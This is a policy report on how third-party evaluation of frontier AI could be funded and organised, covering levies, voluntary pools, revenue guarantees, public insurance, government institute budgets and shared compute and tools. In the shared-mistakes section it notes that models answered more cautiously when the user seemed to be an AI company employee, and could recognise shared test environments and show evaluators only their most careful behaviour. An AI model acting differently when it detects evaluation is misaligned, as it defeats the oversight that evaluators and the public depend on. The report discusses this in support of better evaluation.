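Competition law may restrict voluntary cooperation between companies. Competitors that jointly fund evaluators could agree to cap what they pay, boycott an evaluator they dislike, or share their plans for releasing new models. Any of these could hurt evaluators or customers, even if the companies called the agreement a safety measure.

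Koivula and Tlaie reply that an independent non-profit with advisers from outside the industry would help address the problem. It could collect contributions under a published formula and keep each company's information from the others. These safeguards should be enough for a simple pool. They would be less reassuring if the companies also promised not to release a model until the fund's evaluator had finished, because that promise would directly limit competition. A compulsory levy largely avoids the problem because the law requires each company to pay, so the companies don't have to agree on anything among themselves.

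### Free riding in voluntary pools

The free-rider problem among customers also affects developers that pool their money. Suppose every $1 million a fund spends is worth $300,000 to each of six developers, through fewer incidents and greater public trust. Together they gain $1.8 million. But a developer that contributes the $1 million alone recovers only $300,000, and it would gain the same amount if a rival paid instead. Without a binding agreement, all six might contribute nothing.

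Voluntary pools sometimes work. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a boiler explosion in Germany in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure their steam boilers. The inspection companies known as TÜV grew out of it. Members had a direct reason to pay because the association inspected their own boilers and they shared the losses from accidents. A frontier developer gains less from evaluation because outsiders would suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe.

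The International Accord also attracted more than 200 companies, but they joined after a disaster and under intense public pressure. Even then, Walmart, Gap and others formed a rival scheme with weaker obligations. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would likewise have an opt-in fee. It would need to offer a valuable benefit, such as easier access to government contracts, or the least careful developers would stay out. A voluntary pool is worth starting because it could test the assignment process before a law takes effect, but it is unlikely to pay for evaluation across the whole industry.

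### One administrator's mistakes

A central administrator that favours the wrong method could weaken every assessment, whereas a bad choice by a developer hiring its own evaluator affects only one. Evaluators would also hesitate to criticise the administrator. An evaluator that earned $10 million a year from the fund would have as much to lose by offending the administrator as it now has by offending a large client.

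The small market for evaluators makes this worse. Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, so even a choice between those two organisations could involve a conflict of interest. A committee that excluded everyone with such ties might have few experts left to judge the bids.

Competitive bidding could also be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months, and a public tender can easily take that long. The administrator could instead approve several evaluators for each type of risk in advance, agree prices with them once a year, and choose among them within days of a developer having a model ready.

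The protected reserve in Kalkar and colleagues' design would pay for repeat assessments, which would help reveal mistakes. For the riskiest models, the fund could appoint two evaluators that used different methods and let both publish, much as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends for embedded evaluators. This would double the cost of those assessments. The administrator should also not be the only source of money. Evaluators with independent donors could investigate questions the fund had overlooked, or publish evidence that its preferred method did not work.

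## What a public backstop for private evaluators could be

Governments can fund evaluation through a levy on developers, but they can also commit taxpayers' money in case private demand falls short. Supporters often call this commitment a public backstop. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from the American agency that advises the president on information policy, recommended that the federal government learn to evaluate AI itself and "provide a backstop to ensure independent auditors provide adequate assurance". Others use the term for grants, purchases or insurance, which cost very different amounts and solve different problems.

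### Five commitments with one name

| Commitment | What the government does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Pays evaluators for research, training or new methods | Rivals can copy a good method without paying for it |
| Guaranteed purchases | Promises to buy evaluations or top up an evaluator's income | Evaluators will not hire staff for demand that may never arrive |
| Insurance | Covers losses too large for private insurers | One flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once |
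| Public evaluator | Tests models with its own staff | No private evaluator has the necessary access, clearance or independence |
| Public checks | Accredits private evaluators and re-examines their work | Customers cannot tell a careful evaluator from a careless one |

Grants suit work that competitors can copy, such as a better test for deceptive behaviour. But grants do not bring the evaluator customers, and most end after a few years.

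Guaranteed purchases reduce sellers' uncertainty about future sales. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received the subsidy only for vaccines that they supplied and that met a set standard, so the donors did not have to choose a manufacturer in advance. A government could similarly promise to buy 20 frontier evaluations a year. It would be buying them on behalf of people outside the AI companies, who would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, so the purchase could be worthwhile even if no developer would make it. But it is much harder to specify a good evaluation than a good vaccine.

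Government insurance pays for damage, so it creates work for evaluators only if the government requires an evaluation before covering a developer. A public evaluator replaces private work, which is sometimes necessary because certain tests require secret information about weapons. Public checks on private assessments are closest to what NTIA meant. They cost the least because the government needs to examine only a sample, but they don't give anyone a reason to commission an assessment.

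These commitments work better together. If a government guaranteed purchases without checking quality, evaluators would have an incentive to produce the cheapest report it would accept.

### A revenue guarantee compared with a flat grant

Suppose an evaluator has fixed costs of $30 million a year for staff, secure premises and research, and, for simplicity, each assessment costs nothing extra. The government guarantees the evaluator an annual income of $30 million. If sales reach only $20 million, the government pays the remaining $10 million, and if they reach $40 million, it pays nothing.

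If both kinds of year are equally likely, the guarantee costs the government an average of $5 million a year. The table compares it with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Government pays in bad year ($ million) | Evaluator's income in bad year | Government pays in good year | Evaluator's income in good year | Average cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
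| Guarantee of $30 million | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Flat grant of $5 million | 5 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Flat grant of $10 million | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Guarantee covering 80% of the shortfall | 8 | 28 | 0 | 40 | 4 |

A $5 million grant costs the same as the guarantee on average but leaves the evaluator $5 million short in a bad year, when it might have to dismiss hard-to-replace specialists. A $10 million grant covers the bad year but costs twice as much on average. The guarantee is the cheaper way to keep a team together, as long as sales recover. If sales stayed at $20 million, the guarantee would cost $10 million every year, and if they fell to zero, it would cost $30 million a year, so a government would need to cap the payments and set an end date.

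The grant gives the evaluator a better incentive to find customers than the full guarantee does. Under the guarantee, every extra dollar of sales below $30 million reduces the government's payment by a dollar, so an evaluator with $20 million in sales gains nothing from winning another $5 million contract, and loses money if the work adds any cost. It could also cut its price from $3 million to $2 million to please a developer and let taxpayers make up the difference. Covering only 80% of the shortfall lets the evaluator keep 20 cents of each extra dollar, though it leaves a $2 million gap in the bad year.

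Unlike the grant, the guarantee can also make an evaluator more independent, though it protects evaluators with sales near the floor much better than those with sales well above it. If an evaluator with $30 million in sales loses a $10 million client after reporting a danger, the government replaces all the lost income. An evaluator with $40 million in sales that loses the same client falls to the $30 million floor and receives nothing, so it still has $10 million to lose by reporting the danger.

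In this example, sales average $30 million, so an evaluator with enough savings could survive the bad years without help. But new evaluators rarely have such savings, and a bad year may come before they can build them. The government could also ask for some of its money back. British wind farms on government-backed contracts receive extra money when electricity is cheap and return money when it is expensive. If the evaluator returned half of its income above $30 million, the government would recover $5 million in the good year, which would reduce the guarantee's average cost to $2.5 million a year.

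### What governments spend now

No government has announced a revenue guarantee for evaluators. Most of the existing money goes to public evaluators and grants.

Britain has made the largest commitment of any government discussed here. DSIT (2025) allocated the UK's AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, to maintain the institute's existing work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October, without specifying the period it covers. If the institute received the new money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its annual budget would rise by two-thirds, to £100 million.

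OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The institute has no regulatory powers, so it depends on developers' cooperation. But it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

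The AI Security Institute also supports outside researchers and reports more than £15 million in grant funding. Its £5 million Challenge Fund pays up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund can support at least 25 projects, but each grant is less than a tenth of the cost of a $3 million assessment, so the fund can help to develop a new test but cannot keep an evaluator in business.

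The American centre has much less money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. That would pay for three $3 million assessments or half of one $20 million evaluation, with almost nothing left for permanent staff. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that amount because he could not yet say exactly what the centre required.

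The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer reports that the British budget is almost six times as large, but one-eighth fits the official figures better, since the British £60 million is $78 million at $1.30 to the pound. The US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

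The centre's results are harder to judge. Its earlier tests found problems that developers fixed, and in July its staff were still testing frontier models. But the system cards that credit the British institute list no findings from the American centre, and in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework may lead to more government testing, but developers can still refuse to take part.

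The European Union relies more on contractors. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, split into six contracts, most of them for particular risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The average contract is worth about €1.5 million, which helps explain why METR's work for the European AI Office supplies only a small part of its income. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the Commission used these powers, a contractor working for it could have legal backing that American and British evaluators lack.

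The EU and its member states have also put more than €220 million into testing facilities for AI products in manufacturing, healthcare, farming and cities. The facilities help companies check whether a product works in realistic conditions, so they support enterprise assurance far more than frontier evaluation.

### Britain's support for private assurance

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for private AI assurance includes an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of finding and managing risks from highly capable systems. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July but reported no awards. The first round was due to open in the spring, so it is too early to know whether the fund will produce methods that customers want.

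The roadmap also considers three ways the government could check evaluators: certify individual professionals, certify the methods they use, or accredit whole firms. The UK government chose to start with individuals and is bringing together professional and standards bodies to write a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills. It judged the market too young for the other two. Best practice is still changing, and certifying a particular method could make evaluators slow to replace it. Certification can also take a long time. In a survey the roadmap cites, approval under an international cybersecurity scheme took six months to a year on average.

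This caution is reasonable, but a code of ethics will not help a customer choose between two evaluators next year. The government could compare evaluators sooner by giving several of them the same model with known faults and publishing how many each found. This test would not require agreement on methods.

Government purchases may help more. The October package included another £60 million for a scheme that pays companies to solve problems in healthcare and in AI security, assurance and safe adoption. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade body techUK, gives the figure as £80 million and calls the scheme a "demand-side mechanism" for smaller firms. The scheme is the closest British example of a guaranteed purchase, although the government has not said how much of the money will go to assurance.

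### The agreements with Scale AI and Microsoft

Some agreements between governments and companies involve little or no public payment. In February 2025 Scale AI, which prepares training data and tests models, agreed to develop evaluations with the American centre. Scale AI said that developers of any size could volunteer to have it test their models and choose whether to share the results with government institutes. It presented this as a way for the government to avoid building its own expensive testing operation.

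Neither side has published the financial terms. The deal appears to be a cooperative research agreement, to which American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and facilities but not money. If so, Scale pays its own costs, gains access to government expertise, and gains an endorsement that may help it sell other services.

The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared in October 2026, 20 months after the announcement. It contains 600 questions about chemistry that could have harmless or harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, while the best reached around 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers cannot train their models on it.

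These are useful findings, and the government obtained a new test cheaply. But Scale ran the tests and announced the results, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would exclude an embedded evaluator with such an owner. The government could reduce the problem by repeating some of Scale's tests itself, including those of Meta's models.

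Microsoft made agreements with the American and British governments in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with the American centre on adversarial testing, including shared datasets and procedures. Microsoft will work with the British institute to study dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Governments will also test Microsoft's frontier models.

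Microsoft has not disclosed who pays or who decides what to publish. Presumably each government pays its own staff and Microsoft supplies its models and engineers. The missing publication terms are the bigger concern, because secret tests could make Microsoft's models safer but would give customers and insurers no evidence to use. In the same month, the Commerce Department removed details of the American centre's testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI from its website without explanation.

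### The Oxford criteria for dividing the work

The Oxford Martin School paper *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* offers a method for deciding when a government should design an evaluation itself and when others should. Someone other than the designer may run the evaluation, but they often need to know how the test was built to interpret the result.

The paper sets out eight criteria. Four concern the risk: how much specialist knowledge the work requires, whether it involves secret information, how urgent it is, and whether the designer has good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much model access it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it requires, and how easily someone else can verify that the evaluation works.

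Officials first exclude any candidate without the necessary skills, security clearance, access or money. They then compare the speed and independence of the rest. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, officials should ask whether a public body would notice a badly designed test, and how soon.

For example, a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon might need classified information and deep access to the model, so the paper assigns it to a government institute. A test of whether a model helps novices use publicly available information about such weapons needs neither. The paper recommends that governments fund several outside groups to design tests of this second kind, and perhaps require developers to design some too. It recommends the same for tests of whether criminals could use a model for cyberattacks through its ordinary interface.

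These assignments are sensible, but the criteria can conflict and the paper doesn't weight them. If a new danger appears suddenly, the developer may be able to design a test fastest but also have the strongest reason to make it easy to pass. The method also assumes that a competent public institute exists. An American official who followed it might assign the government a test that $10 million a year does not cover.

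Another of the paper's suggestions, which would cost much less, is for a government institute to negotiate access to a model on behalf of a private evaluator, even if someone else pays the evaluator. Developers would find it harder to refuse a government than a small non-profit, and the institute would see the terms that developers usually keep confidential.

The paper suggests that governments might pay some of evaluators' costs for the next two to four years and later concentrate on overseeing a private market. This plan seems realistic for enterprise assurance, which has many potential customers. It is less convincing for tests of catastrophic risk, because most of the potential victims would still be outside the market after four years.

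### What terrorism and nuclear insurance show

Private insurers can't easily cover a disaster that affects thousands of customers at once. American terrorism insurance shows how a government can restore cover that insurers have withdrawn. Insurers lost more than $30 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many then excluded terrorism from their policies because their own insurers would no longer share the risk.

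The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the cost of large attacks. Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in the relevant premiums last year and receives $700 million in claims. It pays the first $200 million, which is 20% of those premiums. The government pays 80% of the other $500 million, or $400 million, and the insurer pays the remaining $100 million. A similar law for AI would stop insurers from excluding AI failures and limit what they could lose from a flaw in a widely used model.

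The programme paid no claims in its first two decades, so nobody knows how well it would work after a disaster. It covers only attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, and the Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Certification would also be difficult in an AI programme. If thousands of AI agents attacked different companies over several weeks, an official would have to decide whether the attacks were one event and whether AI had caused them.

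Its incentives are also wrong for AI. The government charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers money later through surcharges on business policies generally, so careful businesses do not pay a lower rate than careless ones. This is tolerable for terrorism, which a shopkeeper can do little to prevent, but an AI developer has a great deal of influence over whether its model is dangerous.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison because operators can cause their own disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each large reactor must have $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. The United States has about 95 reactors, so this provides around $16 billion in all. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

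Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates every plant. The operators pay for it, and their mutual insurer uses its ratings to help set premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) explains that operators accepted this scrutiny largely because they feared another accident anywhere would turn the public against them all.

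The nuclear industry's arrangement is the best precedent for insurance that helps pay for evaluation, but frontier AI developers would find it harder to copy because they compete directly and would worry about revealing their methods. Most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they could share safety information without losing customers.

The limit on liability is the worst part of the nuclear model. In the earlier example, a $20 million evaluation halved a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. If the law limited the developer's liability to $2 billion, the evaluation would reduce its expected liability by only $10 million (0.5% of $2 billion), so the developer would not buy it. A government that offered such protection should therefore require developers to buy the evaluation, or charge riskier developers more for the protection.

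*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government cover with a fee based on each developer's risk. The risk estimates would come from surveys of experts, including the developers' own. In principle, developers would then pay for safety work whenever it reduced the fee by more than it cost. But experts disagree enormously about catastrophic risks, so the fee would be open to constant dispute. Independent evaluations could narrow the disagreement, so the government has good reason to buy some before it sets the fees.

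The government could also insure evaluators. The Oxford paper suggests that public institutes might temporarily take on third-party evaluators' liability, because uncertainty about future lawsuits may discourage new evaluators or lead them to accept bad contracts. But evaluators would have less reason to be careful if they lost less when they missed a danger. The government could cover honest mistakes and leave evaluators liable for recklessness or for hiding what they found.

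### Whether public money would do more harm than good

Public funding can reduce private funding. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied more than 8,000 American charities and estimated that government grants reduced private donations by about 75% of the grants' value, mainly because the charities put less effort into fundraising. At that rate, a $10 million grant would add only about $2.5 million to an evaluator's budget. Government testing can similarly reduce private evaluators' sales, since developers have less reason to pay for work that a government institute does for free.

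Defenders can reply that governments should pay for work that nobody else would fund, such as tests that need secret information, and make grants conditional on the evaluator raising other money. Replacing private money may also be worthwhile when that money comes from the developer being evaluated. An evaluator that swapped $7.5 million of such fees for public money would have the same budget but could be more candid. Displacement, a strong objection to general grants for popular charities, is therefore a weaker objection to payments that make evaluators independent of their clients.

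Critics also worry about supporting weak firms. A revenue guarantee pays the most to evaluators that sell the least. Some of them will have lost customers because their work was poor, but others may have lost them by reporting problems that developers wanted to hide. The government could not tell the two groups apart from sales alone, so it would have to examine their work. It could offer the guarantee only to evaluators that passed regular checks and lower the guaranteed income each year. If officials could not judge quality, they would do better to buy individual evaluations and stop buying from any evaluator whose work later proved bad.

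The objection that public support makes developers less careful applies mostly to public insurance. A developer that expects taxpayers to pay for a disaster has less to lose from causing one. The usual remedy is to make the developer pay the first part of any loss, but this works only up to the value of its assets. Defenders of public insurance argue that governments will probably have to help the victims of an AI catastrophe whether or not they promised to. If so, an explicit programme that charges developers fees and requires evaluations is better than an unstated promise with no fees or requirements. This argument is persuasive for very large losses, but developers and their insurers can pay for smaller ones, so public cover for those would mostly be a subsidy.

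Dependence on politics is the hardest objection to answer, because it has already affected the American centre. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent agency has led it temporarily since then. Former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to help the industry, while others hope that closer ties to the president will bring it more influence and money.

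The centre's funding is also uncertain. In late November, Congress was still negotiating science budgets for fiscal 2027, and temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. An evaluator that depended on American government contracts could not safely promise its staff jobs for the following year.

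Politics can also work in evaluators' favour. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to amend the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Members of both parties have supported more money for the American centre. But evaluators need steady support more than occasional enthusiasm, since training a specialist can take longer than a term of Congress.

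The British institute's five-year budget shows that a government can offer more stability, although DSIT describes the figures as a guide and can move money between programmes. Legislators could add legal protections, such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish findings by a set date. For private evaluators, a multi-year contract is safer than a budget plan because a new government would usually have to pay compensation to cancel it.

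## Sharing compute, staff and tools

Evaluation budgets go further if evaluators share resources instead of each buying the same things. Software is easy to share because adding a second user costs almost nothing. Computers and secure rooms are harder to share because two teams cannot use the same one at once. Specialists are the hardest to share because few people have the skills, and some of them have ties to developers.

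### What it costs to run the tests

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the cost of running several public benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks. A single agent run on GAIA, a test of everyday research and web tasks, cost up to $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

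A single run is often misleading. On one customer service benchmark, agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single attempt, but only 25% when they had to succeed on all eight attempts. Repeating the leaderboard's whole programme eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers have cut the computing needed for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 without much changing how models rank. Agent tests shrink by a factor of 3.5 at most, because each task is a long series of actions.

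Evaluators also underestimate agents if they stop them too early. In *More compute, more capability*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents increasingly high token limits. About 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks were solved only when agents could use at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it could use at least 30 million. Increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the researchers' estimate of the longest hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours of human work to 14.

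Suppose an evaluator runs 78 hacking tasks ten times each, and tokens cost $5 per million on average. The runs would cost at most $9,750 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, and up to $195,000 with a limit of 50 million. An evaluator that can afford only the lower limit may greatly underestimate the model's abilities, so a shortage of compute can make results falsely reassuring.

Ben Cottier estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. He also noted that any given capability quickly becomes cheaper to run. The falling cost helps academics, who can study a model a year after its release, but is little help to evaluators who must report before release.

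### What evaluators pay their staff

People cost more than computing. The table shows salaries from recent job advertisements by METR, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. AISI's figures come from its *Research Engineer* advertisement, and METR's come from three, including the older *Senior Software Engineer* and *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. Pounds are converted to dollars at $1.30.

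| Employer and post | Advertised salary | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| METR, research staff | $250,000–$450,000 | Same |
| METR, application security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 | Same |
| METR, senior software engineer (2025 or earlier) | $240,558–$318,138 | Same |
| AISI, research engineer (most offers) | £65,000–£145,000 | $84,500–$188,500 |
| Alan Turing Institute, two-year post with security vetting | £70,179–£85,000 | $91,000–$111,000 |
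| Alan Turing Institute, research associate | £45,505–£51,465 | $59,000–$67,000 |

METR's lowest research salary is about a third higher than the top of AISI's usual range. AISI pays a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on base salary. For someone earning £85,000 to £95,000, the base is £47,355, so the contribution is about £13,700 and narrows the gap only slightly.

Developers' pay is harder to compare. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI laboratories, so METR's figures are a rough guide to developers' salaries. Developers can also offer shares, which a non-profit cannot, and these may be worth more than the salary.

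The 24 person-months of Apollo Research's work at OpenAI would cost $700,000 in salaries at the middle of METR's research salary range, more than three times the cost of the larger hacking test in the example above. The same work would cost about $273,000 at the middle of AISI's range. Government institutes can therefore buy more labour for the same money, if people accept the lower pay.

### Paying human experts once

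Evaluators often measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so they pay experts to attempt it. These human baselines are expensive. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, estimates that frontier models complete tasks near the limit of their ability for roughly 3% of what human labour would cost. At that rate, if an expert took ten hours at $150 an hour, the human attempt would cost $1,500 and the model's about $45.

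METR's RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, used 71 expert attempts with a limit of eight hours each. At $150 an hour, the attempts would cost up to $85,200. If five evaluators each repeated them, they would spend up to $426,000 in total and learn little more than they would from a single set.

Sharing baselines is therefore one of the easiest ways to save money, but publishing the tasks as well would let developers train models on them. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing the times and giving the tasks only to other trusted evaluators. The savings also don't last long, because new tasks need new human attempts. METR says its time-horizon tasks are close to saturation, meaning the best models solve nearly all of them, and it is working on a replacement.

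### One test facility or five

Sharing secure facilities could save the most money. Suppose five evaluators each need an isolated network to safely test agents that hack. If each builds its own for $8 million, they spend $40 million in total. A shared facility would also cost $8 million to build, plus $1 million to keep the evaluators' data apart and $1 million per evaluator to arrange access and adapt their tests. That comes to $14 million, so sharing would save $26 million.

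Specialised needs reduce the saving. One evaluator may want to test industrial control systems, while another needs rooms approved for classified material. If each had to add $5.2 million of its own equipment, the five would spend another $26 million, and sharing would save nothing.

Queues can cancel the saving more slowly. Say each of the five evaluators runs four two-week tests a year. The shared facility is then busy for only 40 weeks a year, but queues can still form because developers often release models at about the same time. If all five evaluators ask for it on the same day, the last waits eight weeks and the average wait is four. A team that costs $60,000 a week and has no other work would lose $240,000 in an average wait. If this happened four times a year, the five teams would together lose $4.8 million a year, which would cancel the saving in about five and a half years. The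 last evaluator's report might also arrive after the model's release.

A flaw in a shared facility could cost even more. Suppose each facility has a 10% chance of containing a fault that hides a dangerous ability, and one correct warning is enough for the developer to fix the problem. If five evaluators use separate facilities and faults occur independently, the chance that all five miss the danger is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, compared with one in ten if they share a facility. The $20 million evaluation in the earlier example reduced expected losses by $50 million, so a 10% chance that it fails would cost society an expected $5 million per model. By the sixth model, the total expected loss would exceed the $26 million saved.

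| Arrangement | Building and access ($ million) | Average wait if all five ask at once | Chance that every evaluator misses the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate facilities | 40 | None | 0.001% |
| One shared facility | 14 | 4 weeks | 10% |
| Two shared facilities, designed separately | 23 | 1.6 weeks | 1% |

Two shared facilities are the best choice on these figures. They cost $9 million more than one but still save $17 million, and they greatly reduce both the queue and the risk of a common flaw. A different team would have to design each one, since a copy of the first facility would probably have the same faults.

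Kalkar and colleagues describe the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), an initiative at Virginia State University that provides shared infrastructure for studying what happens when people use AI in realistic conditions. Two of the paper's authors organise it. FRAME is better suited to enterprise assurance than to tests of AI's hacking or weapons capabilities, which need much tighter security.

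### Inspect

The best working example of sharing is Inspect, software that AISI released in 2024. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a method for the agent to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect sends the tasks to a model, runs the agent's code in an isolated environment and records each step. Its open-source licence lets anyone, including developers and commercial evaluators, use and modify it for free.

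METR replaced its own software, Vivaria, with Inspect, and its Hawk system runs Inspect evaluations in the cloud. Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool that uses one AI system to probe another, is also built on Inspect. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a Partnership on AI brief by Dias, lists Inspect, Petri and Singapore's Project Moonshot among the free tools that evaluators in developing countries could use.

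If three engineers took a year to write software like Inspect, it would cost about $840,000 at the middle of METR's 2025 salary range for software engineers. Five evaluators each writing their own version would spend $4.2 million in total. Using Inspect avoids much of this expense, although its users still pay for tokens, tasks and staff. They also depend on a government institute that could stop maintaining it. The open-source licence limits this risk because it lets others maintain their own version.

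Evaluators could share results as well as software. Hugging Face argues in an article that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may all pay to run the same test because none publishes detailed records that the others could use. If all four ran PaperBench in full, they would spend $38,000. If the first shared its records, the other three could spend their combined $28,500 on new tests. The article promotes Every Eval Ever, a common format for such records, and Inspect's logs can be converted to it.

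This is a good way to avoid waste among independent researchers. But an auditor that relied on a developer's record would not provide the independent check it was hired for. It could repeat a random sample of the tests and spend the rest of its budget looking for problems the developer missed.

### Shared mistakes

Errors in a shared test affect every evaluator that uses it. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a popular customer service benchmark. Any evaluator that used those tasks without checking them would have overestimated agents' abilities. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also removed one of its agent programs from a related test after finding that the program leaked data.

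Models may also learn to recognise a widely used test environment. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments in which the evaluator Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be an AI company employee. If a model could similarly recognise a facility shared by all evaluators, they might all see its most careful behaviour.

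Evaluators may think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that many evaluators and employees of frontier developers share social networks and have similar ideas about AI risk. They warned of a "monoculture". Shared training could make this worse.

Supporters of shared tools can answer that private tests contain mistakes too, and fewer people can find them. The leaderboard's researchers found the leaked data by studying detailed logs, and others could do the same with any test whose records are public. This is a strong argument for sharing the software that runs tests, because openness makes bugs easier to catch. It is a weaker argument for sharing the tests themselves, because evaluators who look for the same danger in the same way may never notice that they are missing another. Evaluators can reasonably share the software while each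 keeps some tasks private.

### Public research computers

Britain and the United States both let researchers use publicly funded computers. The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced AI chips, and Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers at British universities can apply for free computing time, and some competitions are also open to companies. The British government promised AISI priority access when it announced the resource in 2023.

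The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. NTIA reported that the task force behind it wanted a single portal to computing, data, testbeds and software. American universities and non-profits can apply, so METR could qualify. Small companies, including new commercial evaluators, can apply only if they already have a federal grant. The first awards went mostly to university researchers, and there is little public evidence that specialist frontier evaluators rely on either country's computers.

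One likely reason is that these computers cannot run the models that frontier evaluators most want to test, because developers of closed models keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on servers they control. An evaluator with thousands of free chips still needs the developer's permission to use such a model, and most of the computing happens on the developer's servers.

Public computers are much more useful for testing open-weight models, which anyone can download, than for testing closed ones. Dias reports that standard tests of medium to large models typically need at least four to eight advanced chips, and that the largest models may need dozens. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the rate Hugging Face uses, eight chips would cost $14,400 for a 30-day month. Free computing time would spare a university group this large expense. The group could also develop methods on open models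 that others later apply to closed ones.

Shared facilities might eventually make it easier to negotiate access to closed models. A developer that refuses to send its weights to five small organisations might agree to install them at one secure site after inspecting it, but a law or contract would still have to give the developer a reason to agree.

### Developers' model credits

Developers can reduce the cost of testing closed models by giving researchers credits. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 per project, and Anthropic has a similar programme for work on AI safety and alignment. Independent researchers can apply to both. However, $1,000 covers about a third of the most expensive GAIA run, or a tenth of a PaperBench run. METR gets free tokens through separate arrangements with developers, which an unknown evaluator would struggle to obtain.

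Credits usually give evaluators only the access an ordinary customer has, and the developer's usage rules still apply. An evaluator that asks a model for help with a cyberattack may have its account suspended unless it has special permission. The developer also decides who receives the credits.

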